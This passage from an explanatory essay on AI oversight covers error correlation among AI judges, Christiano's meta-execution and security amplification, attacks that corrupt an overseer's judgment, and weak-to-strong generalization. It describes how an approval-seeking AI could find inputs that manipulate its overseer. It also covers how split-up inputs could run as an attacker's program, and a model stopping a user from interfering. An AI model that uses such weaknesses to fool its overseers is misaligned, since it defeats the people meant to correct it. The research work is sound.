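Mixing strong and weak models changed the correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and freely downloadable ones. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three-company panel, which had no weak judges, did better, at 93.3 percent. On a second set of comparisons, where the leading models had less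 of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3 percent to 68.0 percent.

Some strong judges fail in different ways. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was often too strict with coding agents and treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On average, the three models' errors overlapped by only 21 percent on coding tasks and 16 percent on research reports, though this is probably still more than chance would produce. If two judges each erred independently on 8 percent of items, they would both be wrong on about 4 percent of the items that at least one of them got wrong.

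Correlations between pairs of judges' errors can also mislead about how accurate the majority will be. Imagine four questions and three judges, each of whom gets two questions wrong, with any two judges sharing exactly one mistake. If all three fail on the first question and each fails alone on one of the others, the majority gets three of the four right. If instead a different pair fails on each of three questions and nobody fails on the fourth, the majority gets only one right. The correlation between every pair of judges' errors is zero in both cases.

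Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that these pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails at once. That rate limits how accurate any vote can be, since a vote can't choose an answer that nobody gave. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed together 5.2 percent of the time, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The estimate rests on only 17 problems.

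A group's vote may be wrong even when one of its members has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent and the best single model on 90.5 percent. H may benefit more from investigating a varied panel's objections than from counting its votes.

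### Correlated evidence in a safety assessment

Pieces of evidence can share an error, just as judges can. Suppose H now recognises the assumption behind the ten experiments and, after reading the results, is 90 percent sure that it holds. If it holds, the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.1 percent. If it fails, the experiments provide no evidence either way, and the chance is still 50 percent. The overall chance is therefore about 5 percent, fifty times H's original estimate. A hundred more experiments of the same kind would leave it at about 5 percent unless they tested the assumption.

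Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to AI researchers' shared training, reviewers' shared biases, and the research process itself, because projects share methods and concepts even when different people or models carry them out. Agents trained against the same flawed reward model will also share its flaws.

Some of these links are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others are unknown. As with the three judges, a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. AI researchers can also produce far more papers than people can, which gives H more links to find.

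H could ask an assistant to pick out the few most important papers, which would leave fewer correlations to consider, but H would then have to trust the assistant's judgment. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another. Engineers have proposed using these networks to map the evidence in other safety cases. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing AI agents on predictions about sets of correlated events, where the outcomes would show whether the agents combine such evidence correctly.

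## Breaking inputs into small pieces to avoid the ones that trigger bad judgment

Voting fails on inputs that mislead nearly every copy of the overseer. Christiano gave the example of a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage a shared project. If ten copies read the argument, it persuades all ten. He called such an input an attack and used the term "security amplification" for the task of making attacks harder to find.

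Christiano cared more about how hard it is to find a bad input than about what share of inputs are bad. An AI trained to win H's approval would search for whatever H approves of most strongly, and could find a trick that H would never meet by chance. Human judgment can probably be corrupted in many ways, including by threats, trickery or faults in the software that displays the question. A model trained to imitate H would inherit these weaknesses. Christiano hoped to make the overseer harder to attack, train a model on the result, and repeat, with each round multiplying the difficulty of an attack. This could remove only the weaknesses that came from H, and training can add new ones. It would also have to work without anyone knowing what the attacks are, because the attacker may be cleverer than H.

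### How meta-execution works

Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, keeps any single copy of H from seeing the whole input. The system stores the input as a tree of messages. Each message contains a little text and some pointers, which are labels for other messages or other copies of H. A copy that receives "Is [1] a good reason to do [2]?" sees only those words and the two labels. It can open a pointer to read the text behind it, start a new copy, send a copy a question, or reply to whoever asked. Its questions can include pointers it has never opened. Each copy has a fixed budget for viewing and sending messages, and must pass on part of it when it delegates.

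His test case was an overseer who fails on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy of the overseer splits a sentence containing the phrase into words, and a separate copy looks at each word. Other copies then assemble the meaning, which is that someone is not doing a certain activity, and the activity stays behind a pointer. The system can now reason about the sentence, though no copy has read the phrase.

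The copies might still write the phrase by accident when they talk to one another. Christiano suggested varying their behaviour at random, so that an attacker can't predict their exact words. If the phrase then turns up only in an occasional run, the failures it causes are rare and independent, and voting can reduce them. This only works if the phrase is unusual. Christiano thought nothing could really help an overseer who fails on words as common as "one more".

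### The argument from complexity

The general argument assumes that an input needs some minimum complexity to corrupt H. If the system keeps splitting questions until every piece is below that minimum, no copy of H sees an input complex enough to corrupt it. An attacker then has to corrupt the group as a whole, which takes a more complex input than corrupting one person. A group built out of groups should be even harder to corrupt.

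Christiano listed five things the argument needs. Someone has to define a procedure for splitting questions and a suitable measure of complexity. They also have to show that every question above some basic level of complexity splits into strictly simpler ones, that every question below that level is safe, and that the group stays corrigible as long as each member does.

Meta-execution was his candidate for the procedure. To measure complexity, he imagined asking a person to think up a question at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that the person comes up with question Q, its complexity in bits is

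k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

A question that the person would think of once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one they would think of once in a million tries has about 20. Half the time, the person takes a detour: they think of a random question, imagine answering it, and pick one of the N sub-questions that come up. This makes a sub-question likely if many larger questions lead to it. "When did [1] happen?" could come from asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to the sub-question Q′, then

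μ(Q′) ≥ [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

If each question has 16 sub-questions and Q′ has 64 equally likely parent questions, Q′ is at least twice as likely as any one parent, and so at least one bit simpler. If Q′ has only eight parents, the formula guarantees only that it is at least a quarter as likely as any one of them, so it could be two bits more complex than its parent. A sub-question therefore has to leave out enough that nobody could easily guess its parent. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and hoped for a better one.

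He thought people could test directly whether simple questions are safe. He estimated that one person writing a question every thirty seconds for a working year would produce about 200,000, and ten people would produce two million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so checking the equivalent of 100 million random questions seemed easy. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions contained no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions.

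William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) works out what those limits would mean in practice. A set of 10⁸ possible inputs allows about ten words of ordinary English, and a set of 10³⁰ allows about 38. An image could have between 6 and 24 grey pixels. Since the set is finite, developers could in principle record H's response to every input in a lookup table and replace H with it. Anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could do a task should therefore doubt that meta-execution could. Many readers had pictured an overseer who spends between fifteen minutes and a day on each question and reads whatever they like. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he understood how much more restricted the overseer would be.

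### A petition in pieces

H receives a six-hundred-word petition to release the new model. It opens with a photograph of a dying girl, then says that her doctors used an early version to find a promising drug and that anyone who delays the release is letting her die. H and every copy of H always give in to stories like this, so a vote of 101 copies would favour release.

Under meta-execution, one copy gets the question "Do the records in [1] support the claim in [2]?" Another gets "Would delaying [3] delay [4]?" and answers no, because the hospital already has access to the model. No copy sees the girl, the photograph and the accusation together. The copy that writes the verdict learns that one claim is well supported and another is false.

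But the petition also says, in different paragraphs, that the model answered every question the patients asked, and that many patients asked how far they could exceed their prescribed dose. Read separately, the first claim is praise for the model and the second is a fact about patients. Together they suggest that the model gives dangerous medical advice, and a calm reader of the whole petition might well notice this. H could have copies check every pair of claims, but thirty claims make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Larger groups would also show each copy more of the story that H was supposed to avoid. The safety report raises the same problem, because a copy that sees only one of its ten experiments cannot notice that they share an assumption.

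The girl's story might also make H understand how much harm a delay would do. If H would still give the story great weight after long reflection, splitting the petition has removed a good reason along with the manipulation.

Christiano accepted that splitting inputs would make the system lose some abilities, such as those of Wei Dai's translator. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and have to consult a dictionary. He hoped that enough copies of this "impoverished overseer" could still learn what they needed from outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai replied that the system would still face the same choice between large and small pieces when it consulted the experts.

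Christiano took some encouragement from an informal game suggested by Irving's work on debate. Two players argue about what an image shows, and the judge may look at only one pixel. One player says the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, supports this with a claim about where two lines meet, and keeps making narrower claims until the dispute is about a single pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest player could win quite easily, and that amplification could probably classify images in the same way.

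### Safe pieces and an unsafe whole

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and Eric Langlois won $3,000 for a comment on meta-execution (*Prize for probable problems*). Langlois argued that a system of messages and pointers can run any computer program. One pointer can hold the program's memory and another can mark the current position, while each copy carries out a trivial step such as "if the symbol in [1] is 0, write 1". An attacker might therefore write an input that the copies treat as a program. Each copy would see only a harmless step, but the system as a whole could produce any output the attacker chose.

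Langlois accepted that a particular overseer might refuse to run such programs, but he thought it would be difficult to build a useful general system that always refused, because computer systems so often gain the ability to run them by accident. In return-oriented programming, for instance, an attacker takes control without adding code, by jumping between fragments of the existing program. An attacker could similarly exploit H by chaining together habits that the copies already have. Saunders added that if such inputs can't be ruled out, developers have to hope that they are hard to find or rarely work. In that case, he said, showing each copy only a small piece of the input may do harm, because no copy sees enough to recognise an attack.

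This is one way that good parts could fail to make a good whole, as Yudkowsky objected. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he also considered a group that searches for whatever its members approve of. If the search became much smarter than the members, he expected it to hack them, since people "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful search.

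Questions that look innocent separately can also combine to cause harm without an attacker. Christiano imagined a copy that asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to [1]?", where [1] is the first answer. The second question treats a rough guess about the user as a fixed goal, and the best way to achieve a fixed goal may include stopping the user from interfering. Christiano preferred to ask what to do given that [1] is only a best guess about the user's values, which leaves a reason to check with the user. He concluded that the scheme needs more from H than good sense, because H would have to understand this danger in advance.

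### Biases that fit in a single piece

Even a short question can trigger a systematic bias. "Does a yearly accident risk of 1 in 10,000 matter?" is ten words long, about the size that Christiano felt safe with. A reviewer who discounts rare harms will answer no every time, and splitting the question further won't change that.

The complexity argument depends on simple questions being safe, but a common bias affects simple questions too. Christiano expected security amplification to work only if the starting overseer seldom failed on random inputs. By failure he meant roughly that the system doesn't do even approximately what people want, which is more extreme than underrating a risk. Meta-execution was a defence against rare and severe failures of judgment, so it could have succeeded completely and still left H's everyday biases in place.

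Christiano discussed intuitions that nobody can break down, such as a person's panic at a thought experiment about torture. The system could ask about many variants of the case, look for reasons to distrust the intuition, and treat H's reaction as one piece of evidence among several. This would help with a reviewer who ignores accident risks only when they appear as fractions in the report, but a reviewer who ignores them in every form would give the same answer to every variant. If a reaction survived all these tests, Christiano wasn't sure on what grounds anyone could call it a vulnerability.

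Christiano was similarly unsure about an argument that convinces H, still convinces H after H reviews an abstract record of why it was convincing, and so on at every further level. If such an argument could be plainly wrong, further rounds could never make the system harder to attack than it is to find that argument. He struggled to imagine a plausible example and thought that H would, in a sense, endorse being convinced. But H's endorsement is weak protection against a bias, because someone who discounts rare harms is likely to approve of reasoning that also discounts them.

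### What became of the idea

Christiano expected experiments to settle many of these questions, since people can play the part of the copies. A tester could choose a simple idea and see whether people can make good decisions about material that contains it without encountering the idea themselves. He spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic about it, though he doubted it was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

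He later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution on its own "can't work", though the basic approach to security amplification still seemed plausible to him. One supporter of amplification thought that an overseer who sees only tiny pieces was unlikely to keep up with rival AI systems. People largely stopped discussing the idea, and someone who searched the forum LessWrong for both terms found one passing reference in three years.

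The underlying problem remains when AI models take over the checking. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model's weaknesses if the helper's output is its training signal. The paper also suggests that iterated amplification might, at best, let developers steer the search away from inputs that could be attacks.

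Researchers now approach the problem in other ways. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists several newer forms of debate among its open problems in the theory of supervising stronger systems. ARC, the research centre Christiano founded, studies how models behave on untested inputs. Its working rule is never to assume that a model will behave on these as it did on tested inputs, even if it has done well on a hundred random ones.

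## How the choice of sub-questions carries the overseer's framing

H has to choose the sub-questions, whatever their size, and a poor choice can bias the verdict even when every sub-answer is correct. H might leave out a question that matters, give one possibility more branches than another, or combine the answers by the wrong rule. Better assistants don't solve these problems, because an assistant can answer its own question perfectly without seeing the full list.

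Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, using tools that, like H's tree, split a large judgment into smaller ones before anyone makes them. One is the fault tree, which engineers draw to sort the things that could go wrong with a machine into categories. Another is the weighted list of relevant factors that consultants use to help a firm choose a site for a new office.

### Causes missing from the list

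In the classic 1978 experiment, which they describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each cause. One group saw a diagram with six named causes, including the battery, the ignition and mischief, plus a seventh category for all other problems. Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the six causes removed.

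Students with the full diagram put 7.8 percent of the delays under "all other problems". For the group that did not see the starting system, the ignition or mischief, that category should have grown to 46.8 percent, since it now had to cover those causes too, but it only doubled. These students therefore shifted roughly 31 of every 100 delays from the hidden causes to the three still shown. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start.

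Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly as the students. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still did not adjust fully for the missing causes.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes they cannot see, they may be unsure what each category covers, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. They found support for the first two explanations but not the third. If they are right, telling H to be suspicious of the list will not help much, because H needs someone to name the missing items.

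For the safety report, H might ask about hacking, biological weapons and deception, and add a line for "other dangers". Even if the assistants described the first three correctly, H would give too little weight to "other dangers".

### Describing one possibility in more detail

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which depends on the evidence and examples it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

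s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

"Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but the longer description usually has more support because it reminds people of cases they would otherwise have missed. Tversky and Koehler called listing the cases in this way "unpacking". Suppose accidents have a support of 3 and all other causes of death have a support of 7, so the judged probability of an accident is 30 percent. If unpacking accidents raises their support to 5, the probability of an accident rises to 42 percent. If unpacking the other causes instead raises their support to 12, the probability of an accident falls to 20 percent.

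The theory also predicts that when people judge the probability of each part of an event separately, their estimates will add up to more than their estimate for the whole event. A tree that gives each part to a different copy of H and adds the estimates could therefore overestimate a danger without any copy making an obvious mistake. Tversky and Koehler found a smaller effect when people estimated frequencies, so H might do a little better by asking how many models out of a hundred would fail in a given way.

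Unpacking can also lower estimates, as Wisniewski and colleagues found when descriptions named atypical examples. If a question asks whether the developer will have to withdraw the model and mentions only a trademark dispute and a data-centre fire as possible causes, H may think of withdrawal as a freak event.

### Giving one possibility more branches

Reminding people of examples is only part of the explanation. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked people how likely a business school other than Wharton was to top the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in the question did not raise the estimates. But when people had to give each of those schools its own probability, the total went up significantly.

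In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) explain this as a bias towards equal probabilities. Someone who sees n branches starts by giving each a probability of 1/n, then adjusts too little for what they know. Their answer therefore depends on the number of branches, an effect known as partition dependence.

Even specialists' estimates can depend on how a list divides the possibilities. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, report a test on members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study how to make such estimates. The members predicted how large their society would be in five years. When "more than 1,000" was one of five ranges, the median probability they gave it was 12 percent. When the list split that range into four of its five options, the median total for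 those four was 27 percent.

The bias was much larger on an unfamiliar subject. Fox and Clemen asked business students where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. Most knew nothing about the Jakarta index, and the median student gave "4,000 or below" a probability of 25 percent when it was one of four branches and 75 percent when it was split into three of the four, exactly what equal shares per branch would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the figures were 25 and 50 percent.

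The wording of a question can suggest a list of possibilities even when the question doesn't state one. In an experiment by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, students who judged whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week gave a median probability of 30 percent. Students who judged whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday gave 15 percent. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

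Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in most of the tasks, but it was weaker. They found no consistent effect on one set of questions or in a task where people chose whether to take a bet. In the original betting task, the wording had raised the share who took the bet from 11 to 23 percent. The betting result matters because H has to decide about the release as well as state a probability, and a framing that moves H's estimate by a few points may not change the decision.

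Using many judges does not remove the bias if they all see the same branches. In a 2013 study described by The Journalist's Resource, Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Craig Fox and Thomas Langer found partition dependence in the prices of prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. The effect appeared both in the laboratory and in real markets.

More evidence might reduce this bias better than more judges would. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models the bias as a starting belief that all the options are equally likely, which matters less as a person draws on more remembered or imagined cases. Suppose H starts with one imaginary case for each of two branches, then recalls ten similar models, one of which the developer had to withdraw. H's estimate of the chance of withdrawal is 2 out of 12, or 17 percent. If assistants instead find a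 hundred cases with ten withdrawals, the estimate is 11 out of 102, or 11 percent. Amplification could therefore reduce this bias where relevant cases exist, but it would help much less with a question such as whether a new kind of model is scheming, for which there may be no cases to find.

### A worked example

The following numbers are made up, but they show how the bias could move through a tree. Suppose the true chance that the developer will have to withdraw the model within a year is 10 percent. H gives 70 percent of the weight to the true probability and shares the other 30 percent equally among the n branches on the list:

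judged probability = 0.7 × true probability + 0.3/n

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this general form to look for ways to reduce partition dependence.

If the list has two branches, withdrawal and no withdrawal, H reports 22 percent for withdrawal. If H divides "no withdrawal" into four ways the year could go well, withdrawal is one branch of five and H reports 13 percent. If H divides withdrawal into four possible reasons and leaves "no withdrawal" whole, the four reasons add up to 31 percent. A developer who refuses any release with more than a 20 percent chance of withdrawal would approve the model only under the second list, though the evidence is the same for all three.

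The position of the branches also matters. If H first judged whether there will be a withdrawal at all, and then divided that probability among the four reasons, the total would stay at 22 percent. Langer and Fox found a similar effect when they asked business students to divide retirement savings among shares, bonds and property. The students first split the money between two companies and then among each company's funds. They put a median of 38 percent into property when it was one company's only fund, but 20 or 24 percent when that company also offered bonds or shares.

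If H's figure goes to another copy of H one level up and that copy simply uses the number, the error stays the same size. But if the copy treats the number as the best available evidence and makes its own two-way judgment with the same bias, 13 percent becomes 24 percent and 31 percent becomes 37 percent. The two figures are now less than 13 points apart instead of 18, but both are further from the true 10 percent. Comparisons of different splits to detect the bias should therefore use the figures from the level where H made them, because agreement at higher levels can be misleading.

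### Splitting what the overseer values

The number of branches can also change how much people say they care about something. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked business students to weigh three features of a future job: security, income and career opportunities. Different groups saw these divided into three to six attributes. One group gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group, which saw it split into the stability of the firm and the student's own job security, gave these weights of 0.20 and 0.24, for a total of 0.44.

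That difference is large enough to change a decision. One job might score 80 out of 100 for security and 50 for everything else, while another scores 50 and 70. With a weight of 0.30 on security, the second job wins by 64 points to 59. With a weight of 0.44, the first wins by about 63 to 61. Even students who knew every fact about both jobs could choose differently because of how someone drew up the list.

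If the correct weight for job security is whatever a student would settle on after long reflection, the experiment shows that at least one of the two groups gave the wrong weight, but not which one. Splitting job security might exaggerate its importance, or it might remind students of something they care about. Weber and colleagues found a somewhat smaller bias with methods that infer the weights from people's judgments of whole options. For H, that would mean comparing some complete releases instead of always judging one feature at a time.

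Fox, Ratner and Lieb found that the order of the questions can also affect which idea of fairness people apply. They asked people to divide an inheritance among six grandchildren, two from one son and four from another. Dividing the money equally between the families gives the first two a quarter each and the other four an eighth each, while dividing it equally among the grandchildren gives everyone a sixth. When people had to divide the money between the families first, 25 percent treated the families equally, compared with 8.5 percent of those who went straight to the grandchildren. Most people in both groups still gave every grandchild the same amount.

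An H deciding how to divide the benefits and risks of a release faces the same problem. Asking first about countries and then about people could lead to a different answer from asking about people directly. The assistants can't correct this by finding more facts, because the people in the experiment already had all the relevant facts.

### Combining correct answers by the wrong rule

Suppose the new model has five safeguards, each with a 10 percent chance of failing during the year, and the assistants estimate all five chances correctly. If the safeguards fail independently and any single failure causes an accident, the chance of an accident is 41 percent. If they fail independently but an accident happens only when all five fail, the chance is 1 in 100,000. If all five depend on the same piece of software and always fail together, the chance is 10 percent whether an accident requires one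 failure or five.

An assistant that studies one safeguard cannot tell which of these cases applies. H has to know how the safeguards fit together, or write another question to find out. H's original mistake with the ten experiments was of this kind.

### Experiments on working in pieces

Early experiments on amplification with people mostly tested whether a group can do the work in pieces, which Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called factored cognition. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought's researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants could identify some of the bad arguments by spotting implausible steps, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought concluded that the method was fragile even for arguments with only a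 few steps. Because participants did not split the arguments themselves, the experiment tested how well people judge the pieces but not how well they choose them.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks choosing the pieces is the harder part. In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), he cited Ought's experiments among his reasons for doubting that people can split difficult problems well. His criticism resembles the complaint about bureaucracies. The psychology experiments suggest a different danger. The question of why a car won't start is easy to split, but people still gave precise answers that depended on which causes someone had left on the list.

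Researchers could test a language model for the same bias by giving it identical evidence once with a two-branch list and once with a five-branch list. A copy that answers one version has no memory of the other, so researchers can test the same model on both, whereas experiments with people usually need separate groups.

### Using several splits

H could ask several assistants to split the question independently and then merge their lists. This would reduce omissions to the extent that the assistants overlook different things. Copies of one model may all overlook the same danger. Models from different companies also make correlated errors, so mixing them may not help much.

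Several splits can also expose the effect of the number of branches, but H should not just average the results. In the worked example, the three lists gave 22, 13 and 31 percent, which average 22 percent, more than double the true figure. H can get closer by comparing the results. Moving from two branches to five cut withdrawal's equal share by 30 points, from 50 to 20 percent, and H's estimate fell by 9 points. Equal shares must therefore have 30 percent of the weight. They account for 15 of the 22 points in the two-branch answer, and dividing the remaining 7 by 0.7 gives the correct 10 percent.

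Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, developed a model to estimate and correct similar biases in the weights people give to attributes. The model assumes that people start with equal weights within each part of the tree. However, the strength of the bias varies. Students relied entirely on equal shares for the Jakarta index but not for the NASDAQ, so a correction that works on one part of the safety report could be badly wrong on another. H would have to estimate the bias separately for each kind of question.

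### Letting an opponent add branches

Letting an opponent propose missing branches addresses omissions more directly, because H only has to recognise that a danger belongs on the list rather than think of it. The opponent also has a reason to look for dangers that H would prefer to ignore.

The same power worsens the effect of the number of branches. An opponent who wants H to refuse the release can divide withdrawal into four genuine reasons and raise H's estimate from 22 to 31 percent without saying anything false, while one who wants H to approve it can divide the alternative and lower the estimate to 13 percent. If the rules require the same number of branches on each side, neither opponent can gain this way, and H's estimate returns to 22 percent, which is still too high.

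In the business-school experiment, naming the other schools inside one question did not raise the estimate. This suggests another rule, under which opponents could add examples to the description of an existing branch but could not create a new branch with its own probability. An opponent could still make a danger seem unlikely by adding strange examples, as the results of Wisniewski and colleagues suggest, so someone would have to check that the examples were typical.

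### Fixing the rule in advance

If H chooses how to combine the answers before seeing them, H cannot pick whichever rule gives the preferred verdict. Other people can also test the rule on past cases with known outcomes. Choosing the rule in advance helps only with the recombination step. It does not add a missing branch, and a rule that wrongly treats the five safeguards as independent will repeat that mistake on every report.

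A well-chosen rule can also reduce the effect of the number of branches. In the worked example, H could judge "a security fault or a court ruling" against everything else, do the same for "a court ruling" alone, and subtract the second answer from the first. Equal shares add 15 points to both answers, so the subtraction removes them and leaves 0.7 times the chance that a security fault causes a withdrawal. If H repeats this for every branch, including "no withdrawal", and scales the results to add up to 100 percent, all the probabilities are correct. The method requires H to have the same bias in every two-way judgment and the list of branches to be complete.

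When a question is about values, someone still has to choose the rule. Fixing an equal split between families before anyone mentions the inheritance makes the result predictable, but it doesn't show that the split is fair. H could work through the questions in both orders and see that some grandchildren get a quarter of the money in one and a sixth in the other. H would then at least know that the order had been deciding a moral question.

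## What a trained model copies from random and from patterned errors

In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant, the student, to match the answers, or labels, that H and the current assistants gave. A perfect copy would repeat every mistake in the labels. The student can become more accurate than its supervisor only if it fails to reproduce some labels and most of those are wrong.

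Neural networks cope well with random mistakes in their training data. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the right digit stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Yudkowsky thinks it is misleading to infer from this that a few bad verdicts from H would do little harm, because human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A description of H predicts H's answers better if it includes these errors, so a model that learns faithfully from H will learn them too.

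In 2015 Christiano argued that a model trained on people's labels for videos might learn either what the videos show or what a person would say about them. The two nearly always agree, but they differ on a video that offers $100 to anyone who labels it an apple, since a person might take the money. Yudkowsky's argument implies that a good enough learner ends up predicting what the person would say. One reply is that the result depends on which of the two a given network can learn more easily from limited data, starting from what it has already learned.

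### Equal error rates, different students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training large language models on the answers of much smaller ones. They measured how much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels was recovered. For example, if the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, and the student reaches 75 percent with the supervisor's labels but would reach 90 percent with correct ones, it has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. They use "weak-to-strong generalization" to mean that a student ends up more accurate than the weaker supervisor that labelled its data.

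In an appendix, Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. They made six sets of labels for each task, one of which came from a small model. For each of the other five, they flipped just enough correct answers to match the small model's error rate. In one set they flipped answers at random. In the other four they flipped answers on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions where a well-trained large model was least sure, or those where it was most confidently right. The six sets were equally accurate, but the students trained on them differed widely.

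The type of error also affected whether and when the student learned it. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training, because the student learned the signal but not the noise. A student trained on the small model's labels often improved at first, then began to learn that model's mistakes. Errors on the longest questions were learned much sooner, since question length is easy to detect.

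Burns and colleagues separated the two kinds of error more cleanly in a simpler experiment. The student and its supervisor were both linear classifiers that answered science questions using features from the same language model, but the supervisor could use only some of the features. The student could therefore copy the supervisor exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate. When the supervisor's labels were replaced with equally inaccurate ones whose errors were random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. The researchers then added random errors to the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student removed the added errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, and ended up about as accurate as that supervisor.

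A student trained on H's judgments would never misread 0.3 percent as 3 percent, as H sometimes does late in the afternoon, but it would share H's habit of counting ten related experiments as independent evidence.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. They doubted that this would carry over to human supervisors. A large model may not easily represent the errors peculiar to a small one, but it was trained on a great deal of human writing and may represent human errors very well. To simulate this, they added the supervisor's answer to each question, followed by "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent.

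They also tried adding a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovered share from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. When the question included the supervisor's answer, the recovered share was less than 5 percent even with the added term. The method also depends on the student starting with better opinions than H. If the student has absorbed the same bias from human writing, greater confidence would strengthen that bias.

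The students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to H's value judgments. They usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on it.

### The part of an error that a student keeps

For questions with numerical answers, geometry can be used to work out which of a supervisor's errors a trained student model copies. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure mistakes by their average square. The supervisor's answers can be written as f + e, where f gives the correct answer to each question and e is the supervisor's error. The error e can be pictured as an arrow whose squared length is the average squared error. Training gives the student the closest function to f + e that it can represent.

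If those functions form a flat space, as they do for a linear student, training drops a perpendicular from f + e onto the space. Call the part of the error that lies in the space Pe. Provided that the student can represent f, its answers after training are f + Pe. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖e − Pe‖²

The left side is the supervisor's error. The first term on the right is the student's error, and the second is the amount by which the student fails to fit the labels, which is also its improvement over the supervisor.

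Suppose H scores the risk of each new model with error e = (3, 4), where the 3 comes from underrating risk when a report cites many experiments and the 4 comes from a harsher mood in the afternoon. H's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A student that reads only the reports can represent the first component but doesn't know the time of day, so its squared error is 9, which is 16 less than H's. If the data recorded the time of each verdict but the student could not represent the number of experiments, its squared error would be 16, which is 9 less than H's. A student that could represent both would copy H's full squared error of 25.

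Giving a student more information or more flexibility can therefore make it a worse judge, if it uses them to fit H's habits. In this example, H really does judge more harshly in the afternoons, and the student avoids learning this pattern only because it doesn't know the time of day.

The same geometry explains why random errors mostly vanish. Independent errors on 100,000 reports can vary in 100,000 directions, but a linear student with 1,000 adjustable numbers can fit them in only 1,000. On average it copies about 1 percent of their squared size, and half that with twice as many reports. Training on many similar questions averages H's errors much as a large panel does, and leaves the same shared bias. In the example, the underrating of risk stays at 9 however many reports H labels.

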